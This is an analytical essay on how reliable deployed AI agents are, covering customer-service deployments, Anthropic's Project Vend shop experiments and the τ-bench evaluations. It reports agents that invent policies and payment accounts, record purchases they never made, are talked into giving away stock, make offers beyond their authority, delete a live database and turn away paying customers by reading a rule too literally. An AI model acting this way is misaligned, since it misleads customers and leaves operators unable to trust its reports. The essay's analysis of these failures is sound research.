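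Staying with an old model works only temporarily, because providers retire their models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has to replace a model about once a year. The retirement itself can also break software. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that 14 of 180 confirmed migrations involved a silent failure, in which the software kept running without reporting the error. For example, one program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

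A good record with one model is therefore only partial evidence of how its replacement will perform. Long-running agents are also harder to update, because an update can arrive in the middle of a task. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled this for its research agent by running the old and new versions together and gradually shifting traffic to the new one.

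### Have the limits loosened?

The interviewed teams mentioned models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now several generations old. The 2026 evidence covers different systems and questions, so the comparison is rough.

Coding agents do run past ten steps. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from cloud coding agents on GitHub, found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged the everyday use of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers up to June 2026. The median request led to one step after the first, and the mean was 7.8. One request in ten led to 20 or more, and one in a hundred to 86 or more. A developer asked how many steps an agent can take would therefore give a much higher number than one asked how many it usually takes.

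Outside coding, the runs look shorter. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed Microsoft's records from the summer of 2026. Microsoft's Deep Research agent, which searches company documents at length, averaged 9.4 model calls per user request, and its ordinary workplace chat averaged 2.5. So a widely used research agent still typically returns to its user after a modest number of calls. These figures do not show that run lengths have stayed the same since the survey by Pan and colleagues, because they count only model calls and are averages, whereas the survey asked for limits.

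Human approval also remains common. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies had not moved beyond assistants, four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one had several agents working together for clients. Nobody reported an agent completing a whole stage of development alone. According to Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. A survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), reports that people verify 69% of agent decisions. Both companies sell software to firms that build or run agents, and Pan and colleagues' study has no comparable 2025 figures.

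### Weak models, missing tests or sensible design

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes the step limits as a sign that models are not yet reliable enough for long unsupervised runs. Unreliability was surely part of the reason for the limits in 2025. But agents in Pan and colleagues' full data, which include prototypes and research systems, could run for more steps than the deployed agents could. Developers seem to have let agents run longer when no real users depended on the results.

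Missing tests explain more of the pattern, I think it is fair to say, than weak models do.

The one interviewed team that let its agent explore freely ran it only in a sandbox, with strict automated checks on its output. Most teams had nothing comparable. One team spent months writing about 40 test scenarios and six more months reaching roughly 100, and an agent that passed all 100 could still fail about 3% of the time. Three teams struggled to fit agents into their existing automated tests because an agent can behave differently when given the same input.

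Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues reached a similar view from their interviews. In four of the 12 companies, agents could do more in experiments than the company could put into regular use, partly because tests could catch faulty code but could not confirm that the code did what was wanted. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) supports this with theory, deriving a minimum amount of expert evaluation that a company needs before it can automate a given share of the work. A company may therefore limit a capable agent's autonomy only because experts have not evaluated enough of its output.

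Pan and colleagues' questionnaire could not settle whether a lack of tests explains the number of steps, because it did not offer that as a reason. The reasons it offered were task complexity, unpredictable planning and preset limits.

Some limits would make sense even with excellent models and tests. Interviewed teams also capped steps to control cost and waiting time, and a three-stage insurance check doesn't need a hundred steps. *READY or Not* (2026) treats oversight as an ordinary design decision. A company sets a reliability target and looks for the cheapest combination of agent and reviewers that meets it. Under this approach, a better model should reduce the amount of review, provided the company can measure the improvement.

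The longer runs in coding fit the missing-tests explanation, since code comes with compilers and test suites. They don't prove it, because coding is also among the things models do best. A better test would be a field where models have improved greatly but checking has not. Insurance may be one: a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes on authorisations, but the insurer would still learn of the rest through losses and delays.

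## Customer-service agents at Klarna and other companies

A company that uses an agent to answer customers rarely learns whether each answer was right. It can see whether a customer reached an employee, whether the same customer contacted it again, and how some customers rated the conversation. Most published figures measure these things, so they are good evidence of how much work an agent saves employees but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does that work.

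### What counts as resolved

Containment is the share of contacts that end without an employee taking part. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to an employee, so every escalated contact lowers containment. A repeat contact occurs when a customer returns with the same problem within some period, such as a week. The resolution rate is the share of requests settled by the agent alone, and each company chooses its own rules for counting them.

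In an invented example, 100 customers contact a shop and 70 never reach a person. Of those 70, ten give up and eight come back later with the same problem, so the agent settles 52 cases.

| Measure | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Containment | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Escalation | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Repeat contact, among customers who never reached a person | 8 of 70 (11%) |
| Resolution | 52 of 100 (52%) |

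The shop could report a resolution rate of 70% if it counts every contained contact as resolved, or 62% if it subtracts the eight customers who came back but can't identify the ten who gave up. Customers who give up are often hard to identify because they stop typing, just as customers who got what they wanted do.

Even 52% may be too high. If the agent told four of those customers the wrong deadline for returns and they believed it, only 48 got correct help. The shop won't find out until those four customers try to send something back. Containment can also rise without the agent getting better. Suppose the shop hides the button for reaching a person, and five of the 30 customers who would have used it give up instead. Containment rises to 75%, but the agent has still settled 52 cases.

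A high resolution rate also shows little about long chains of steps, since most requests may need only one lookup and one reply.

### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. That February, Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's announcement that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. OpenAI's customer profile, *Klarna*, lists the assistant's first-month results. Some are measurements, and others are conclusions Klarna drew from those measurements.

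| Launch claim | Kind of figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all service chats | Count | How many of them the assistant settled |
| Customer satisfaction on a par with human agents | Rating | Which customers gave a rating, and for what kind of case |
| Under 2 minutes to settle an errand, down from 11 | Measured time | Whether people kept the slower cases |
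| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Measured change | Whether customers were satisfied or gave up |
| More accurate at settling errands | Inference from the fall in repeat inquiries | How many answers were correct |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | Conversion of workload into jobs | How Klarna did the conversion |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Forecast | Whether the savings arrived |

The time savings are less impressive if the assistant got the easier cases. HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished* points out that Klarna kept human agents available and used the assistant for straightforward requests. Suppose human agents had needed five minutes for the easiest two-thirds of cases and 23 minutes for the rest. They would have averaged 11 minutes overall, but the assistant would have saved three minutes, rather than nine, on each case it took over.

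The figure of 700 is also hard to reconstruct. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour working day. If every conversation had taken 11 minutes of one employee's undivided attention, Klarna would have needed about 2,500 people. Human agents often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may have included waiting, so 700 could still be a fair estimate. The figure estimates workload and does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* reports that the figure is unrelated to Klarna's layoff of 700 employees in 2022, a coincidence that has caused some confusion.

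Klarna stopped hiring customer-service staff. According to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*, service quality then declined, customers were dissatisfied, and in May 2025 the company said it had gone back to hiring human agents. That month, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

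If the launch figures were accurate and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents in the first month, then either quality fell later or the ratings missed part of the problem. Customers with difficult cases may have suffered most, since a hiring freeze leaves fewer people to take over when the assistant can't help. Ratings for the assistant could then have stayed high while the service as a whole got worse.

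Klarna did not scale the assistant back. CXM (2025), a customer-experience trade publication, reported from the company's earnings call that November that the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million. The savings come to about $70,000 per agent, compared with $57,000 in the launch forecast. Both are plausible costs for employing one person, so Klarna may have produced the dollar figures simply by multiplying its job estimates by a salary.

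Human agents now seem to have a smaller and more specialised role. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a plan to use them for VIP service while AI answers the easy questions. Klarna has also tested recruiting customers as agents, who log in when demand is high.

Klarna's 2026 figures cover the whole business. In February, the company reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, which it credited to AI and the right staff. By May, Klarna (2026) put revenue per employee at nearly $1.4 million. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that revenue grew 27% and operating costs grew 16% in the second quarter.

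Klarna's headcount and revenue per employee don't show how well the assistant serves customers. Revenue grew 104% between late 2022 and late 2025, so revenue per employee would have doubled even if headcount had stayed the same. Klarna also buys much of its customer service from outside firms, whose workers would not normally appear in its headcount. Judging the assistant's service would require knowing what share of cases it resolved correctly at each level of difficulty, which Klarna's headline figures don't include.

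Klarna has been more cautious with its newest assistant than with its 2024 one, which was available in 23 markets within a month. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that the company released the new assistant on 17 November to a limited number of early users. It is meant to arrange bookings and manage returns, which takes more steps than answering a question.

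### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Commonwealth Bank of Australia went further than Klarna in using contact counts to justify job cuts, and had to reverse the cuts within weeks. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, kept the jobs and admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

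The bank's own number was a weak basis for the decision. Two thousand calls a week is about nine per working day for each of the 45 jobs. Ten people taking 40 calls a day each could have answered all of them. The bank may have had other grounds for the cuts, and the reversal doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers. But the staff could see who was still having to answer the phones, which the call count didn't measure.

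Salesforce, which sells business software including an agent product called Agentforce, has used the agent to answer questions on its own help site since October 2024. In February 2025 it reported that the agent had handled 380,000 requests, resolved 84% of them, and needed an employee for only 2%. The remaining 14% were neither resolved nor escalated. They would correspond to the customers in the invented example who gave up or came back.

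By May the agent had handled 750,000 requests, and Salesforce reported that support cases, the problems customers formally submit to support staff, had fallen 7% from a year earlier. That is a small drop compared with the 84% resolution rate, so many of the resolved requests were probably questions that customers would once have answered by searching the help pages. Growth in the number of customers may have hidden some of the effect.

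In September 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview that he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees to other roles. A 7% fall in cases would not account for a 44% cut in staff, so either the agent took on much more after May or other changes contributed. Salesforce also benefits from this account, since its help site advertises the product.

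Salesforce has meanwhile moved its product towards fixed rules. In October 2025 it introduced Agent Script, which lets a company write some steps as ordinary if-then instructions and leave the rest to the model. That December, The Information reported one reason for the change. Vivint, a home-security company that used Agentforce, had told its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes failed to send it. Vivint and Salesforce solved this with a fixed trigger that sends the survey whatever the model does.

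This is the same remedy as the fixed workflows in Pan and colleagues' survey, and it works best when a program can check whether an action is right. A rule can stop an agent from refunding more than the customer paid, or from issuing the same refund twice. But if more than one customer is named Maria Lopez, a rule can't be used to pick the right one unless something in the conversation identifies her.

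### Wrong answers that reached customers

An employee between the agent and the customer can catch some of the agent's mistakes. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. Their time per case has fallen by 64%. The adviser can still notice a wrong code before the customer gets it, while a customer using a self-service agent has to notice the error without that help.

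In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused his application.

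He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that customers do not have to check one against the other.

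The decision does not bind other courts. It also isn't evidence about current agents, because the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT and the chatbot was probably a much simpler program. But the way it allocated the loss carries over to current agents, so a company that replaces an employee with software is still responsible for what the software tells people.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had a similar problem in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed support, an AI replied under the name "Sam" that a new policy limited each subscription to a single device. Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several users said they were cancelling.

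Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologised and explained that a change meant to make logins more secure had probably caused the problem. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies in its support emails. The original exchange would have counted as a success under a simple containment measure, because the customer got an answer, no employee took part, and customers who cancel do not write back.

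Both of these were single wrong answers outside any long chain of steps, so compounding errors do not explain them. An agent with an excellent record on 50-step tasks could still invent a policy in its first reply, and that reply alone could lose the customer.

### Project Vend, first phase

An agent's sequence of steps is easier to follow in the record of a small shop. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. They called the agent Claudius. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

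Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the messages went only to Andon Labs, which secretly played the wholesaler. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because weeks of history would not fit in the prompt.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money, and its largest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell below cost.

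A sale of this kind could go wrong at several steps. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Customers then persuaded it to give them discount codes, and other customers cited those discounts to get it to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave one cube away. Every tool call in such a sale could succeed, and the loss would appear only in the shop's balance.

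Claudius also made simpler errors. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

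The discounts are the best example of an error that came back after a correction. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, and the new policy may no longer have been in Claudius's prompt.

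On 31 March, one false statement by Claudius led to several more. It referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

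The episode ended with another invented event, a meeting recorded in Claudius's notes in which security staff explained that somebody had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then went back to work. This looks much like the effect Sinha and colleagues measured, in which errors in a model's history make further errors more likely, but Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it stopped.

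### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic thought that many of these mistakes came from poor tools and instructions, so it worked with Andon Labs to change both. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the results. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item.

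| Problem in the first phase | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times | Instructions to research both before replying | Higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises |
| Selling below cost | Purchase cost always visible in the inventory list | Few loss-making weeks by the end, though some branded hats still sold very cheaply |
| Ordering goods before the customer had paid | Payment links, so that Claudius could collect the money first | Less risk of customers not paying |
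| Granting discounts and free items on request | An AI manager and firmer prompts | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but more refunds and store credit |

The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required research step among the most effective changes. The step resembles a check partway through a task. If a cube costs more than the agent was about to charge, the agent finds out while it can still change the price.

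The AI manager, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, was less useful. Its job was to set targets for Claudius and approve financial decisions. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved almost nine in ten. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite its manager.

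Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A second opinion helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes, and shared mistakes were also the difficulty with independent votes in MAKER. A separate agent for designing T-shirts and other branded goods worked better, probably because it had its own job and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

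It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The better results therefore came from an agent that had a person involved at the most expensive step.

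Claudius remained easy to persuade. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. The name then became "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

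Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

In the onion and security cases, a colleague following the conversation stepped in. In an ordinary shop, a customer's chat with the agent is private, so the only person there to step in is the customer, who wants the deal.

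### The later shops

Anthropic next let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop in their newsroom. The reporters were determined customers and talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The same kind of agent had mostly stopped losing money among Anthropic's staff, which suggests that a good record with one group of users may not carry over to another.

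Six months later, newer agents were harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff.

When dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. A false record is worse than a forgotten order, because an agent that later checks its notes will conclude that the items have been bought. Vendo ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson acknowledged that the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

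Petersson, whose company helped to build the original vending machine business, also said of it, "I don't actually think humans can do much better", and added that simpler operations go better. Andon Labs' larger ventures support this. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent at the company's café there ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to stop fresh ones from spoiling.

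At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in 2026, an agent called Luna started with $100,000. About five months later it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 difference must have been the ordinary cost of opening a shop, but the reporter found that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the model. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a stray coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk, who called Luna a "decent manager", sometimes ignored its instructions when following them would have left the sales floor empty.

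The most recent test, by Andon Labs, used the strongest public models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five online businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help allowed. All 15 businesses lost money. The losses ranged from $18 to $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

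| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and a human founder who had just paid for advertising might well have been losing money too. How the agents treated customers is more informative. Andon Labs required them to deliver within 24 hours. Astra applied the rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours. Neon promised customers things it did not yet have. Astra's mistake lost it a sale immediately, while Neon's would come to light only when a customer asked where the order was.

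## Repeated tests on simulated customer service

Researchers who test a service agent in a simulation, unlike a company with real customers, know the right outcome of every case and can repeat it as often as they like. The best-known simulation of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents.

### How τ-bench works

A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, some for reading the company's database and others for changing it. The retail version has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The airline version has 50 tasks and less intuitive rules, for example on baggage and cancellations.

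In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. Her instructions are to take whichever option saves more money and to ask what she would save either way. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04 and the exchanges would save $41.64, so the right outcome is the return. The agent can word its messages as it likes and look up whatever it needs. It passes if the database ends up showing that return and no other change, and its messages gave both amounts.

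This check would catch an agent that refunded the wrong Maria Lopez, because the final records would differ from the correct ones. It is worse at catching mistakes along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy. The check is also weak when the right response is to refuse. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agent tasks, found 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that did nothing would also leave the database in the correct state.

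### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The best agent in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In 55% of them, the agent had entered a wrong detail in a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In most of the others, it had misapplied the policy or left part of the request undone. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's airline score fell by 22.4 points but its retail score fell by only 4.4, so common sense must have been enough for most of its retail successes.

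Scores have since risen substantially, though they vary widely between versions of the test. On the original airline tasks, the best score that developers had reported by May 2026 was 70%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* in October with 80.2%.

τ²-bench also added telecom support, in which the customer has tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. This is closer to a real support call, where the agent may have to talk somebody through changing a setting on their phone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on it, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, so this version can hardly separate the leading models any more. Banking, added in τ³-bench, is much harder. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the scores that the German company Aleph Alpha reported for its Kolibri-1 model: 94.7% on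 telecom, 76.7% on airline and 38.1% on banking.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

All of these scores are averages over single attempts. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task

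pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The first formula looks like the one for compounding, but k is the number of times a whole task is repeated, while n was the number of steps within a task.

Two agents with the same average can differ enormously on these measures:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 17% | Over 99.99% |
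| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k suits bug fixes because an agent can retry until the tests pass. When an agent handles refunds, the shop wants to know whether it will serve the next customer with the same problem equally well, so pass^k is the better measure.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same tasks and failed on the rest. GPT-4o evidently got some tasks right nearly every time, while its results on many others varied.

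Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because one run failed.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the test itself can greatly lower pass^k. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 13 agents on the original airline tasks and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average below 2% on the flawed tasks.

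Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in 2025, and many of the same problems appear in both analyses. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks describes some of them. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail the task.

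Agents with the same pass^5 can also fail in different ways. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to make an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would be expensive for a business with customers like the ones Claudius had at Anthropic.

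### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions can't show how an agent responds when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these responses separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They cited failures such as a Replit agent's deletion of a live database.

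The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions with short answers that the agents had to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried user, changed the format of dates and field names, and made tools fail at a nominal rate of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

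Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike. For outcomes, the score on each task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With four successes in five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five score 0.04 and five score 1. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the outcome repeats and ignores whether it was right. The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions each time, in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and computing.

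Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time normally and 72% of the time when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9 for that change.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it succeeded. One part is calibration, which means that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Another part is discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a shop decide which cases to pass to an employee.

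Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks its rules and how severe the consequences are. They weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. An agent with violations of weight 0.5 on 4% of its tasks scores 0.98, the same as an agent with violations of weight 1 on 2% of its tasks, though a company might much prefer the first. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that good scores on the other measures can't hide rare disasters.

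### What improved and what did not

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, gives scores for all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. The last column of this table summarises the trends that Rabanser and colleagues describe.

| Measure | Lowest and highest of 15 agents | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% and 80% | Large gain |
| Calibration | 0.36 and 0.93 | Clear gain |
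| Tasks without a rule violation | 67% and 99% | Clear gain |
| Discrimination | 0.54 and 0.75 | Some gain on τ-bench, little or none on GAIA |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 and 0.96 | Modest gain, with large differences between models |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 and 1.00 | Most models already near the maximum |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 and 0.87 | Little gain |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent has a fixed set of tools and few valid ways to finish, which may make it easier to behave consistently than on the open web.

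The fall in rule violations matters most for customer service. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each airline conversation for violations such as skipped identity checks, unauthorised changes and wrong amounts of money. The newest models had far fewer violations than the older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Consistency was harder to improve. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

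They also found that most agents handled broken tools well but did worse when a request was reworded. The way they ran the tests may partly explain this difference. In their published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. At a fault rate of 20%, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent, so the fault test was probably much gentler than that rate suggests.

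The rewording test may have been too harsh, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and could change the meaning. In one published example, from a different set of rewordings than the main results, "3 checked bags" became "three total". Dropping "checked" matters because an airline charges for checked bags, and an agent that then booked the wrong number would not have been confused by style alone.

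### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion depends heavily on how they define reliability. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly and had an overall reliability of 0.79. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answered only 25.7% correctly had an overall reliability of 0.82. Its consistency was high because it repeatedly got the same questions wrong.

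Pass^k is closer to the usual meaning of reliability. The published scores are enough to estimate pass^2. With five runs per task,

pass^2 = a − 5(1 − C)/16

where a is accuracy and C is the consistency of outcomes. On GAIA, C was 0.60 for GPT-5.5 and 0.82 for the weaker agent. That gives a pass^2 of about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 20% for the weaker agent, which reverses their order.

Becoming more capable can even lower an agent's consistency score. An agent that goes from failing a task every time to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0 on that task, although the new version is better. Predictability scores tend to rise with capability, even when the agent is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.84 if it is 80%.

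Even by Princeton's own overall score, reliability and accuracy tend to rise together, since the six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six most reliable. Reliability scores vary less than accuracy scores, from 0.69 to 0.87, and start closer to the maximum. The highest accuracy score is 76% of the way from the lowest score to a perfect one, and the highest reliability score is 58% of the way. Reliability therefore still lags accuracy, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

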